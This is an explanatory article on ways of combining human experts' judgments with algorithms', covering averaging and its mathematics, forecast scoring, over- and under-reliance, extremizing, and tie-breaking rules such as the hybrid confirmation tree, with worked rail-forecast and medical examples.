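# Combining human experts and algorithms: averaging, competition and cross-checking

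## Ways of combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's

People and algorithms often judge the same question, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a mammogram shows a tumour. An algorithm here is any procedure a computer can carry out to turn data into a judgment, from a points checklist to a large language model (an AI system that produces text). An organisation that has both judgments can discard one or combine the two. Researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, mostly to see which does better. How to combine them is a separate problem, and much of it is deciding who sees whose answer and when.

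### One question, five arrangements

Suppose that in March a city wants to know whether a new rail line will be carrying passengers by 30 June. An engineer who knows the project puts the chance at 60%. An algorithm that draws on the records of several hundred earlier lines puts it at 80%.

The simplest method is averaging. The engineer and the algorithm each give a number without seeing the other's, and the city combines the two using a rule it fixed beforehand. With equal weights, the result is 70%. Nobody makes a further judgment about this line once both numbers are in. Averaging and voting are both forms of pooling, which means combining separate judgments by a fixed rule.

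In an advice arrangement, the engineer sees the algorithm's 80% and then makes the final forecast. The engineer may keep 60%, adopt 80% or settle on 65%, and may treat the algorithm differently on the next question. Some versions ask for the engineer's own number first, which shows how far the advice moved it. Others show the algorithm's answer from the start. Researchers have studied this arrangement far more than any other. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input.

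Cross-checking also starts from two separate judgments, but the city sets a procedure for disagreements. It might accept the average when the forecasts are within ten points of each other and send wider gaps to a second engineer for arbitration. Here the gap is twenty points, so the second engineer makes the forecast, and may do so with or without seeing the two earlier numbers. The result depends heavily on what counts as a disagreement. If the city had asked only for a yes or a no, 60% and 80% would both have counted as yes, and the case would not have gone to the second engineer. The hybrid confirmation tree works this way. Under this rule, an answer is accepted if a person and an algorithm independently agree on it, and otherwise a second person breaks the tie.

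Competition replaces the procedure with a reward. The city could open a market in a contract that pays $1 if trains run by 30 June and nothing if they do not. At a price of 70 cents, the engineer expects to profit by selling and the algorithm's operator by buying, so they trade. Both can revise their views as the price moves, and neither has to explain them. The city takes its final forecast from the price, which depends on how much money each side stakes as well as on what each believes. Competition can also work without trading if an organiser scores both sets of forecasts after the fact and pays whoever did better.

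In the remaining arrangement, assigned opposition, one party has the job of disagreeing. The engineer thinks an on-time opening is 60% likely. If the algorithm is a language model, the city can instruct it to make the best case for a delay, even though its own estimate is 80%. The engineer reads the objections and then gives a final number. The city can also reverse the roles, with a person assigned to argue against the algorithm's 80%. In either case, an assigned objection is weaker evidence than real disagreement, because real disagreement is informative in itself, while an assigned objection is only as useful as the arguments in it.

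### Scoring a judgment

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. If the line opens on time, the engineer scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the algorithm (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it opens late, the engineer scores 0.36 and the algorithm 0.64. A single question is therefore little evidence of who forecasts better, so researchers average the scores over many questions.

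Yes-or-no judgments, which are common in medicine, need to be scored with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the reader clears. Suppose 1,000 women attend breast screening and 10 have cancer. A reader who recalls 8 of the 10 for further tests, along with 50 of the 990 healthy women, has a sensitivity of 8/10, or 80%, and a specificity of 940/990, or about 95%. Overall accuracy can mislead, because a reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99% of the women but miss every cancer.

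### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of the debate with a short book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By clinical prediction he meant a specialist's informal judgment, and by statistical prediction a rule based on the rates of past outcomes. He found twenty comparisons of the two, on matters such as academic results and parole violation. In almost all of them, the formula did as well as the specialists or better. According to *Don't Touch the Computer*, in the magazine Behavioral Scientist, Meehl could credit the experts with a win in only one study, and only by being generous.

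In the oldest of these comparisons, a simple sum was at least as accurate as two prison psychiatrists at predicting parole violations. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess, in the 1920s, listed 21 factors for men who came before the Illinois parole board, scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. The psychiatrists judged the same kind of cases. When they predicted that a man was unlikely to violate parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%, compared with 86% for Burgess's sum. When they predicted that a man was likely to violate parole, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the sum. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", an option Burgess's method did not have.

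Later reviews broadly repeat Meehl's finding. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians in studies of human health and behaviour. By Recht's tally of the review's 136 predictions, the formula was clearly ahead in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the clinician was clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 52%, 38% and 10%.

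Recht argues that this outcome follows almost by definition from how the contest works. Suppose a group of cases has identical data and the event occurs in a share *q* of them. A forecaster who has only those data must give every case the same forecast *p*, so the group's average Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the group's rate, which a formula can estimate from past counts but a person has to guess. An expert can therefore hardly beat the formula when both get the same data, there are few possible outcomes, the future resembles the past and only the average score matters.

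A badly made or outdated formula can still do worse than a person. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports mixed results. In a simulation, one algorithm made better decisions about pretrial release than judges, who did especially badly with high-risk defendants. But the PSA, a risk score that American courts use, misclassified people more often than judges did and wrongly predicted reoffending more often.

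Meehl himself gave the standard example of what a person may add. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, but the table doesn't include that information. The rail engineer might also know that the signalling contractor went bankrupt last week. Relevant knowledge that the person has and the algorithm lacks is called private information. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but he insisted that somebody should count how often they are right when they claim to have noticed one.

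An article in Behavioral Scientist reports that people generally overrule algorithms too often. They see "broken legs", exceptions that seem to justify overruling the algorithm, everywhere. The article gives a partial counterexample from freestyle chess, in which players may consult programs during the game. For a long time, teams of people and computers did better than computers alone. But the strongest human partners were good club players who overruled the machine only a few times a game, while some grandmasters interfered more and failed. The teams' advantage over the best software also later shrank or vanished.

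### Better than the person, or better than both

A person and an algorithm working together can do better than the person alone but still worse than the algorithm alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as the team having lower error than both the person alone and the algorithm alone. Some researchers call this synergy, and call a gain over the person alone augmentation.

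Whether combining people with AI appears to help depends on the comparison. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23. In one experimental design they cite, the result also depended on the task. The AI was right 73% of the time at detecting fake hotel reviews, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI was also right 73% of the time at classifying photographs of birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

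A person and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with the help of a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 for the better of person and model working separately. The comparison was demanding because the person alone and the language model both already had recommendations from a conventional stock-control formula.

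The potential gain from combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's depends on error correlation, the extent to which the two err on the same cases and in the same direction. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases the algorithm is right on 80 and the person on 70. If the person is right on 12 of the algorithm's 20 errors, someone who always knew which of the two to trust would get 92 right. If the person is right on only 2 of those errors, the maximum is 82. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, formalize the broken-leg case as the condition that the person must be right in some cases where the algorithm is wrong. The potential gain also depends on ability. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), complementarity is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help the person before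 it becomes good enough to replace them, and greater overlap between the two shrinks the range of AI ability where this holds.

### Trusting too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting the algorithm's wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting its right ones. The same person can do both. To measure either properly, an experimenter must record the person's answer before showing them the algorithm's advice. Otherwise, the experimenter can't distinguish a forecaster whom the algorithm misled from one who would have made the same mistake anyway.

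Two further terms, from research on cockpits and control rooms, describe how over-reliance comes about. Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works, as when an engineer stops opening the project files because the algorithm has been right all year. Automation bias means following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when an engineer has read about the contractor's bankruptcy and still signs off on the algorithm's 80%. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated system for their attention.

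Algorithm aversion is people's habit of choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one of their experiments, people predicted how well MBA students would do, after practice rounds that showed them the algorithm's predictions beside their own. Most then declined to use the algorithm, which cost them money. Seeing the algorithm perform made people more averse to it, even when it beat the human forecaster, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

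However, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 measurements of how consumers respond to AI and found that aversion averaged only about a fifth of a standard deviation and varied widely between settings. Another meta-analysis, summarised by MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a person and the task needs no personal touch. It gives sales forecasting as an example. So a forecaster may well trust the algorithm at first and turn against it after its first visible error.

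### Accuracy and alertness

Each of the five arrangements can be judged on how accurate its answers are and on whether it keeps people alert to the algorithm's errors. A more alert person does not always make the team more accurate. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, explains why. Early researchers worried about people following faulty systems, but when a system outperforms experts, the more harmful mistake is often to overrule it when it is right.

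An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua can be read as evidence that people follow algorithms too readily or that they override them too often. He had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications, some with an AI that was right 85% of the time, some with one that was right 75% of the time and some without AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed the AI more blindly. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) reads the accuracy figures as 72.3% for recruiters without AI, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the better one. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted all its recommendations. Collins also doubts that the main finding would replicate, because it only just reached statistical significance and rests on a measure that takes the recruiters' confidence into account.

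A vigilant reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose an algorithm is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who corrects 8 of its 10 errors but also overturns 12 of its correct answers ends up with 86 right, while one who accepts every answer gets 90. Now suppose the algorithm goes out of date, as Recht notes statistical rules tend to when the population changes, and is right on only 60. The reviewer who accepts every answer also drops to 60. The vigilant reviewer, correcting and overturning at the same rates as before, fixes 32 of the 40 errors, overturns 8 of the 60 correct answers and gets 84.

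## The mathematics of averaging

Bates and Granger (1969) argued in *The Combination of Forecasts* that an organisation seeking accuracy should combine two forecasts of the same thing, rather than follow the usual practice of keeping the better one and discarding the other. They argued that the discarded forecast nearly always contains useful extra information. It may draw on data that the other leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Whether it does depends on the size of each forecaster's errors and the correlation between them.

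### The variance of a weighted average

Suppose an engineer and an algorithm each forecast the cost of many rail lines. Both are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. The engineer's errors have a standard deviation of $10 million and the algorithm's $8 million. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is 100 for the engineer and 64 for the algorithm. For an unbiased forecaster, the variance of the errors equals the mean squared error.

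Call the engineer's error on a given line *x* and the algorithm's *y*. If the engineer gets a weight of *w* and the algorithm gets 1 − *w*, the combined forecast has an error of *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*. The square of that is *w*²*x*² + (1 − *w*)²*y*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*xy*. Now average over many lines. If *h* and *a* are the standard deviations for the engineer and the algorithm, *x*² averages *h*², *y*² averages *a*², and *xy* averages ρ*ha*, where ρ is the error correlation, a number between −1 and 1. The variance of the combined forecast is therefore

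*V* = *w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρ*ha*

With equal weights and the numbers above, this comes to (100 + 64 + 160ρ)/4, or 41 + 40ρ. Plotted against *w*, *V* is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

best *w* = (*a*² − ρ*ha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2ρ*ha*)

| Error correlation | Variance of plain average | Best weight on engineer | Variance at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 21 | 0.43 | 19.7 |
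| 0 | 41 | 0.39 | 39.0 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 0.29 | 57.1 |
| 0.8 | 73 | 0 | 64.0 |
| 0.9 | 77 | −0.40 | 60.8 |

The algorithm alone has a variance of 64, so a plain average stops helping once the correlation passes about 0.58. The best weight on the engineer falls to zero at a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of the two standard deviations, and is negative above that. If the engineer's forecast is then higher than the algorithm's, both are probably too high, and the best forecast is lower than either.

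Averaging helps most when the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the engineer is $10 million too high and the algorithm $6 million too low, the average is only $2 million too high. *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), reports that this rarely happens in practice, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. Averaging can also reduce accuracy when one forecast is much worse than the other. Even with uncorrelated errors, a plain average does worse than the algorithm alone once the engineer's standard deviation exceeds about $13.9 million.

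### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The best weights depend on variances and a correlation that a forecaster has to estimate from past errors. The estimated weights often do worse than a simple average. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still says that Bates and Granger's optimal weights perform poorly. In the M-competition, a forecasting contest in the early 1980s that covered 1,001 time series, the simple average beat the individual methods. Wang and colleagues report that simple combinations remained competitive in the later M4 contest, where one with equal weights came third on yearly data.

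Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, trace the problem to estimating the weights. The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed, but estimated weights vary with the sample, and that variation adds to the error of the combined forecast. If the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, the combination can also be biased even if each forecast is unbiased.

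In the rail example, with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the engineer is 0.29. Any other weight raises the variance by the square of its distance from 0.29, multiplied by 84, the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights are off by 0.21, which adds about 3.9 to the variance. An estimated weight does better only if it is typically off by less than 0.21. If the errors are normally distributed and their pattern never changes, that precision requires about 17 earlier lines with known costs. If the algorithm's standard deviation were $9 million instead of $8 million, it would require about 70, because the best weight would be closer to a half. A new version of the algorithm would make some of that history useless.

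Bates and Granger suggested a compromise: weight each forecast by the inverse of its past mean squared error and ignore the correlation. The engineer then gets a weight of 64/164, or 0.39. At a correlation of 0.5, the combined forecast has an error variance of 58.1, close to the minimum of 57.1. Later tests reviewed by Wang and colleagues support this advice, since combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to estimate them. Someone with almost no record of past errors has good reason to use equal weights, as in the half-model, half-manager rule that some researchers recommend to companies.

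### Averaging probabilities

On a yes-or-no question, however, such as whether the line will open by 30 June, the average of the engineer's 60% and the algorithm's 80% must score worse than the better forecast, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and the two forecasts can't fall on opposite sides of it. If the line opens on time, the 70% average has a Brier score of 0.09, between the algorithm's 0.04 and the engineer's 0.16.

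The average can still beat both forecasters over many questions, because the better forecaster is not always the same one. If the line opens on time, the average's Brier score is 0.09, slightly better than 0.10, the mean of the two forecasters' scores. If it opens late, the average scores 0.49 and the mean is 0.50. The gain is always a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, which here is 0.2²/4 = 0.01. So a plain average beats the better forecaster overall if the squared gap, averaged over all the questions, is more than twice the difference between their Brier scores. If the algorithm scores 0.15 overall and the engineer 0.17, their forecasts must typically differ by more than 20 percentage points for the average to beat the algorithm.

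Another method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 80% is odds of 4. For two forecasts, averaging the logarithms of the odds is equivalent to taking the square root of the product of the odds. Here that gives √6, or about 2.45, which converts back to 71%, close to the plain average of 70%. The two methods diverge when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. If the algorithm's forecast were 99%, the plain average would be about 80% and the log-odds average 92%. A forecast of exactly 100% would override any other forecast except 0%, so log-odds averaging needs forecasters who use extreme probabilities carefully.

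No pooling rule has every desirable property. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a 2024 thesis, sets out three. The pooled forecast should match the forecasters when they all agree. The pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities they gave to that event. The result should be the same whether their forecasts are pooled before or after they all learn the same new fact. Plain and weighted averages have the first two properties, and log-odds pooling has the third. Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 80% for an on-time opening, and then good news triples the odds. Averaging before updating gives 87.5%, while updating first gives 87.1%. Log-odds pooling gives 88.0% in either order. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, found that log-odds pooling seemed to do slightly better on their data about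 international events.

### Pushing the result towards 0 or 1

The right combined forecast can be more extreme than either expert's own forecast. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips come up heads. Each expert puts the chance of heads at 2/3. Given both flips, the right forecast is 3/4, which no average of 2/3 and 2/3 can produce. If they had seen the same flip, 2/3 would have been right.

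The rail forecasts work similarly. If half of all lines open on time, and the engineer and the algorithm rely on entirely separate evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds to give 1.5 × 4 = 6, or a probability of 86%. Moving a pooled probability further from 50% in this way is called extremizing. The usual formula turns a pooled probability *p* into *pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*), which multiplies its log-odds by *k*. With *k* = 2, the log-odds average of 71% becomes 86% again. With *k* = 2.5, a value that Baron and colleagues use as an illustration, the plain average of 70% becomes 89%.

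Baron and colleagues give two reasons why an average forecast may need extremizing, or pushing towards 0% or 100%. The first is that probabilities are bounded. If the best available estimate is 99%, a forecaster can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so random error pulls the mean towards the middle. The median avoids this problem, but they found that extremizing improved medians too, which they explain with the second reason. Forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly give moderate forecasts, but the group as a whole has more of the information, so the pooled forecast should be more extreme than the individual ones.

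Pushing the average towards 0 or 1 helps less when an engineer and an algorithm both use the public construction record. In the models of *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the more information forecasters share, the smaller this push should be, and the more often the average should move towards the middle instead. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best *k* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

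The direction of the adjustment depends on the base rate, the share of such events that normally happen. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of an average forecast of 30% for rain in a place where it rains on 20% of days. The forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the adjustment should be upward, even though 30% is closer to 0 than to 100%. Likewise, if 75% of rail lines open on time, the engineer's 60% is evidence of a delay. If the forecasts rest on separate evidence, the combined odds are 1.5 × 4 divided by the base-rate odds of 3, which avoids counting the base rate twice. That gives 67%, lower than the plain average.

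*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the analyst can choose *k* freely. A value that works best on one set of past questions may suit only those questions. Estimated weights have the same problem. When a person and an algorithm have only a short joint record, the analyst has little basis for setting *k* to anything but 1.

### What fixed rules cannot do

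A fixed rule applies the same weights to every question. Suppose the engineer learns of the signalling contractor's bankruptcy and cuts the forecast to 5%, while the algorithm stays at 80%. The plain average is about 43% and the log-odds average 31%. If the engineer is right about the bankruptcy, both are far too high. The best weight for the engineer over many lines may be close to a half, but on this line it should be close to one. Campagner and colleagues also object that fixed weights don't allow for an expert who judges the algorithm's answer case by case.

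Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that a constant weight can never achieve complementarity. Their weights apply to losses, meaning the size of the errors, and not to forecasts, so the result is consistent with the table above, where a plain average has a variance of 41 and beats both 64 and 100. Weighting the two losses equally gives (100 + 64)/2 = 82, and no weighting can give less than 64. A city that tossed a coin to decide whose cost forecast to use would also have an average loss of 82. The result therefore applies to rules that choose between two answers, but not to averages in which opposite errors cancel.

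Within that model, complementarity requires each party to be better on some kinds of case and to get more weight on those kinds. In one example from Donahue and colleagues, doctors have an average loss of 0.75 and an algorithm 0.50, over two equally common kinds of patient. The doctors' losses are 1.15 on the first kind and 0.35 on the second, and the algorithm's are 0.20 and 0.80. If the doctors get a weight of 0.25 on the first kind and 0.75 on the second, the combined loss is 0.45, which is lower than either party's alone. If the losses differ less between the two kinds, at 1.00 and 0.50 for the doctors and 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm, the same weights give 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone. In the first example, the combination still raises the loss for the second kind of patient from the doctors' 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity in their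 model always leaves at least one group worse off than with the doctors alone.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that each party's stated confidence can't reliably show whom to trust. They assume that both parties are calibrated, so that events they call 60% likely happen 60% of the time. Unless it always follows the same party, any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no is less accurate than both parties in some situations. Campagner and colleagues describe this as a result about rules that use only overall accuracy, but it is broader, because these rules use a separate probability from each party in every case.

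A contrived set of 15 rail lines shows how averaging can fail:

| Engineer | Algorithm | Average | Lines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 3 | all on time |
| 30% | 60% | 45% | 3 | all on time |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 7 | all late |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 | all late |

The engineer is calibrated, since 3 of the 5 lines given a 60% chance of opening on time did so, as did 3 of the 10 given a 30% chance. The algorithm is calibrated too. If a forecast above 50% counts as a yes, each gets 10 lines right, but their average gets only 7 right. Using the more confident forecast wherever the two disagree also gets 7 right.

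The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also does not rule out better results for anyone with data on how the two parties' forecasts relate to outcomes. A city that had kept records of both forecasts would notice that these lines opened on time exactly when the engineer and the algorithm disagreed, and could get all 15 right. Pooling can also work when errors are independent, as in the classic result that a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than one juror if each is right more often than not. A party that is completely certain can safely overrule the other, but being 95% sure is not enough for a guarantee, because a forecaster who is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often when the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest putting one party in charge and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes, which would suit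 the engineer who knows about the bankruptcy.

### Averaging when the AI's quality is uncertain

A person can easily compare a new AI model's forecasts with their own, but finding out how well those forecasts match actual outcomes takes much longer. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (July 2026), Byun and Wilder look for a rule that is sure to help even before the AI's accuracy is known. The rule starts from the person's forecast, recalibrated to correct for habits such as overconfidence. It then works out what the AI would normally forecast, given the person's forecast, and adds a cautious fraction of the difference between the AI's actual forecast and that normal one. Suppose the engineer forecasts a cost of $100 million, and the algorithm, which usually forecasts $104 million in such cases, forecasts $114 million this time. With a fraction of 0.2, the rule adds a fifth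 of the $10 million difference and arrives at $102 million. The fraction is the smallest that fits what the person is willing to assume about the AI.

If the two parties' errors have zero or negative correlation and the AI's forecasts track the truth at least a little, the rule always reduces the mean squared error. Positive correlation makes this much harder, because the AI must be better, or the person worse, in proportion to the error they share. Without the uncertainty, any new information in the AI's forecast would be enough to reduce the error.

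Byun and Wilder tested the rule on forecasts from people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. One data set had 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares language models with human forecasters. The other had forecasts of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the experiments. On ForecastBench the rule did no better than the recalibrated human forecasts; both had a mean squared error of 0.154. On the experiments it reduced the error from 0.00524 to 0.00510, or about 3%, which could be chance. Recalibration had already cut the human error by half on the experiments and by more than two-thirds on ForecastBench.

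The high ForecastBench correlation is partly a result of the question format, because on yes-or-no questions both parties' errors always point the same way. The original scores are also strange, since the human forecasts had an error of 0.514 and the AI's had 0.451, while answering 50% every time would give 0.25. Telling the AI to make an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, cut its error to 0.216. A mistake in matching forecasts to outcomes could produce this pattern, and would also inflate the correlation.

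Byun and Wilder also tried to make the AI's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and data set turned a positive correlation negative. It was the same request for an unreasonable forecast, this time on the survey experiments, and it lowered the correlation to −0.338. The AI's own error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the combined forecast's error fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490.

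## The mathematics of checking

Many checks produce only a yes or no. A radiologist recalls a woman or clears her, and a bank approves a loan or refuses it. There are no numbers to average, so the result depends on how disagreements between the two parties are resolved.

### Acting if both say yes, or if either does

An organisation can settle every disagreement in advance by acting only if both parties say yes, or by acting if either does. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compared these rules for firms that screen investment projects, calling a firm that uses the first rule a hierarchy and one that uses the second a polyarchy. Suppose each reviewer approves a good project with probability *g* and a bad one with probability *b*, and the reviewers err independently. A hierarchy then approves *g*² of the good projects and *b*² of the bad ones, while a polyarchy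 approves *g*(2 − *g*) and *b*(2 − *b*). If *g* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.3, the hierarchy approves 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones, and the polyarchy 96% and 51%. The hierarchy always approves fewer bad projects than the polyarchy, but it also rejects more good ones.

The same trade-off appears when one of the reviewers is an algorithm. The breast-screening reader described earlier recalled 8 of 10 women with cancer and 50 of 990 healthy women. Suppose an algorithm flags 9 of the same 10 and 99 of the same 990, and its errors are unrelated to the reader's.

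| Who is recalled | Women with cancer (of 10) | Healthy women (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Those the reader flags | 8 | 50 |
| Those the algorithm flags | 9 | 99 |
| Those both flag | 7.2 | 5 |
| Those either flags | 9.8 | 144 |

The two rules differ only for the roughly 142 women whom just one party flagged. Between two and three of them have cancer, or about 1 in 54. Sah and Stiglitz show that the either-party rule is better exactly when acting on such split decisions does more good than harm on average. Here, it is better if the benefit of finding one more cancer outweighs the harm of about 53 needless recalls. If the reader and the algorithm miss the same tumours, the rules differ less in how many cancers they catch. If the algorithm's 9 cancers included all 8 of the reader's, the both-party rule would catch 8 and the either-party rule 9.

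Combining the rules can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose a firm approves a project if either of two pairs of reviewers approves it unanimously. With the same reviewers as before, it approves 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz prove that enough layers of this kind give perfect screening, and that only the cost prevents it. But every layer needs new, independent judgments, which running the same algorithm four times would not provide.

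### Settling each disagreement on its merits

A person who sees both answers can decide case by case which one to follow. Campagner and colleagues prove when this achieves complementarity. They first assume that when the person and the algorithm agree, the final decision is their shared answer. Under that assumption, the team beats both of its members exactly when each one's answer is right more often than wrong in the cases where it prevails over the other's.

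The proof is by counting. The team's answer can differ from the algorithm's only where the person disagreed and their answer was used. In those cases, the team gains a correct answer relative to the algorithm each time the person was right and loses one each time the person was wrong. The same count, with the roles reversed, compares the team with the person. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, the first condition implies the second.

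Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical datasets in which doctors made one diagnosis without an algorithm's advice and another with it.

| Study | Doctors | Algorithm | Together | Doctors kept their answer: rightly / wrongly | Doctors switched: rightly / wrongly | Better than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | No |
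| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | No |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | Yes |

In the knee MRI study, radiologists who disagreed with the algorithm kept a correct answer 202 times and a wrong one 238 times. The team therefore gave 36 fewer correct answers than the algorithm, and the combination failed. In the colorectal study the counts were 954 and 251, so the team gave 703 more correct answers than the algorithm. Switching to the algorithm helped more often than it hurt in all seven studies, so only the first condition separates the successes from the failures.

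Real doctors sometimes abandoned an answer that they and the algorithm shared, which the first version of the theorem rules out. A fuller version adds the net effect of these cases. In the X-ray study, doctors abandoned a correct shared answer 16 times and a wrong one 10 times. This net loss of six was small compared with the team's gains of 36 over the algorithm and 33 over the doctors alone, though the study used only 12 images. In the colitis study, such cases produced more than half of the team's small gain over the doctors.

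The colorectal figures need some care. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) reports the original study, in which 21 endoscopists each diagnosed 504 videos twice, once with the algorithm's advice and once without, at least two weeks apart. Because they judged each video afresh, some of the apparent corrections may be ordinary inconsistency. The algorithm's accuracy is also uncertain. A later reanalysis put it at 79%, not 73%, which would shrink the team's lead over the algorithm from about seven points to one.

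In all four failures the algorithm was more accurate than the doctors, and in all three successes the doctors were more accurate, if only slightly. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong algorithm discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that the doctors in the failed studies resisted good advice as well as bad. In the four failures, doctors who were right when the algorithm was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 64% in the colorectal study, which succeeded. When the doctors were wrong and the algorithm was right, those in the MRI study accepted its correction in only 46 of 284 cases (16%), compared with 77% in the colorectal study. A more accurate algorithm also makes the first condition harder to meet by arithmetic alone, because the person is then wrong in more of the disagreements.

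### The hybrid confirmation tree

People who judge advice poorly could let someone else settle disagreements. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the rule described earlier, in which a second person breaks the tie.

Suppose each person is right 75% of the time, the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and all three err independently. In 100 cases, the first person and the algorithm are both right in 60 and both wrong in 5. Only the algorithm is right in 20, and only the person in 15. The second person therefore decides 35 cases and gets 75% of them right, or 26.25. The tree's accuracy is 60 + 26.25, or 86.25%. In general, if *p* is each person's accuracy and *a* the algorithm's, the tree's accuracy is

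*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the algorithm are both right. The second covers cases where the algorithm is wrong but both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the algorithm and the second person are right.

A majority vote of three people who are each right 75% of the time is right 84.4% of the time. Even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree, the vote takes an average of 2.375 human judgments per case, compared with 1.35 for the tree. If the algorithm were only as accurate as a person, the tree and the three-person vote would be equally accurate, but the tree would still need fewer human judgments.

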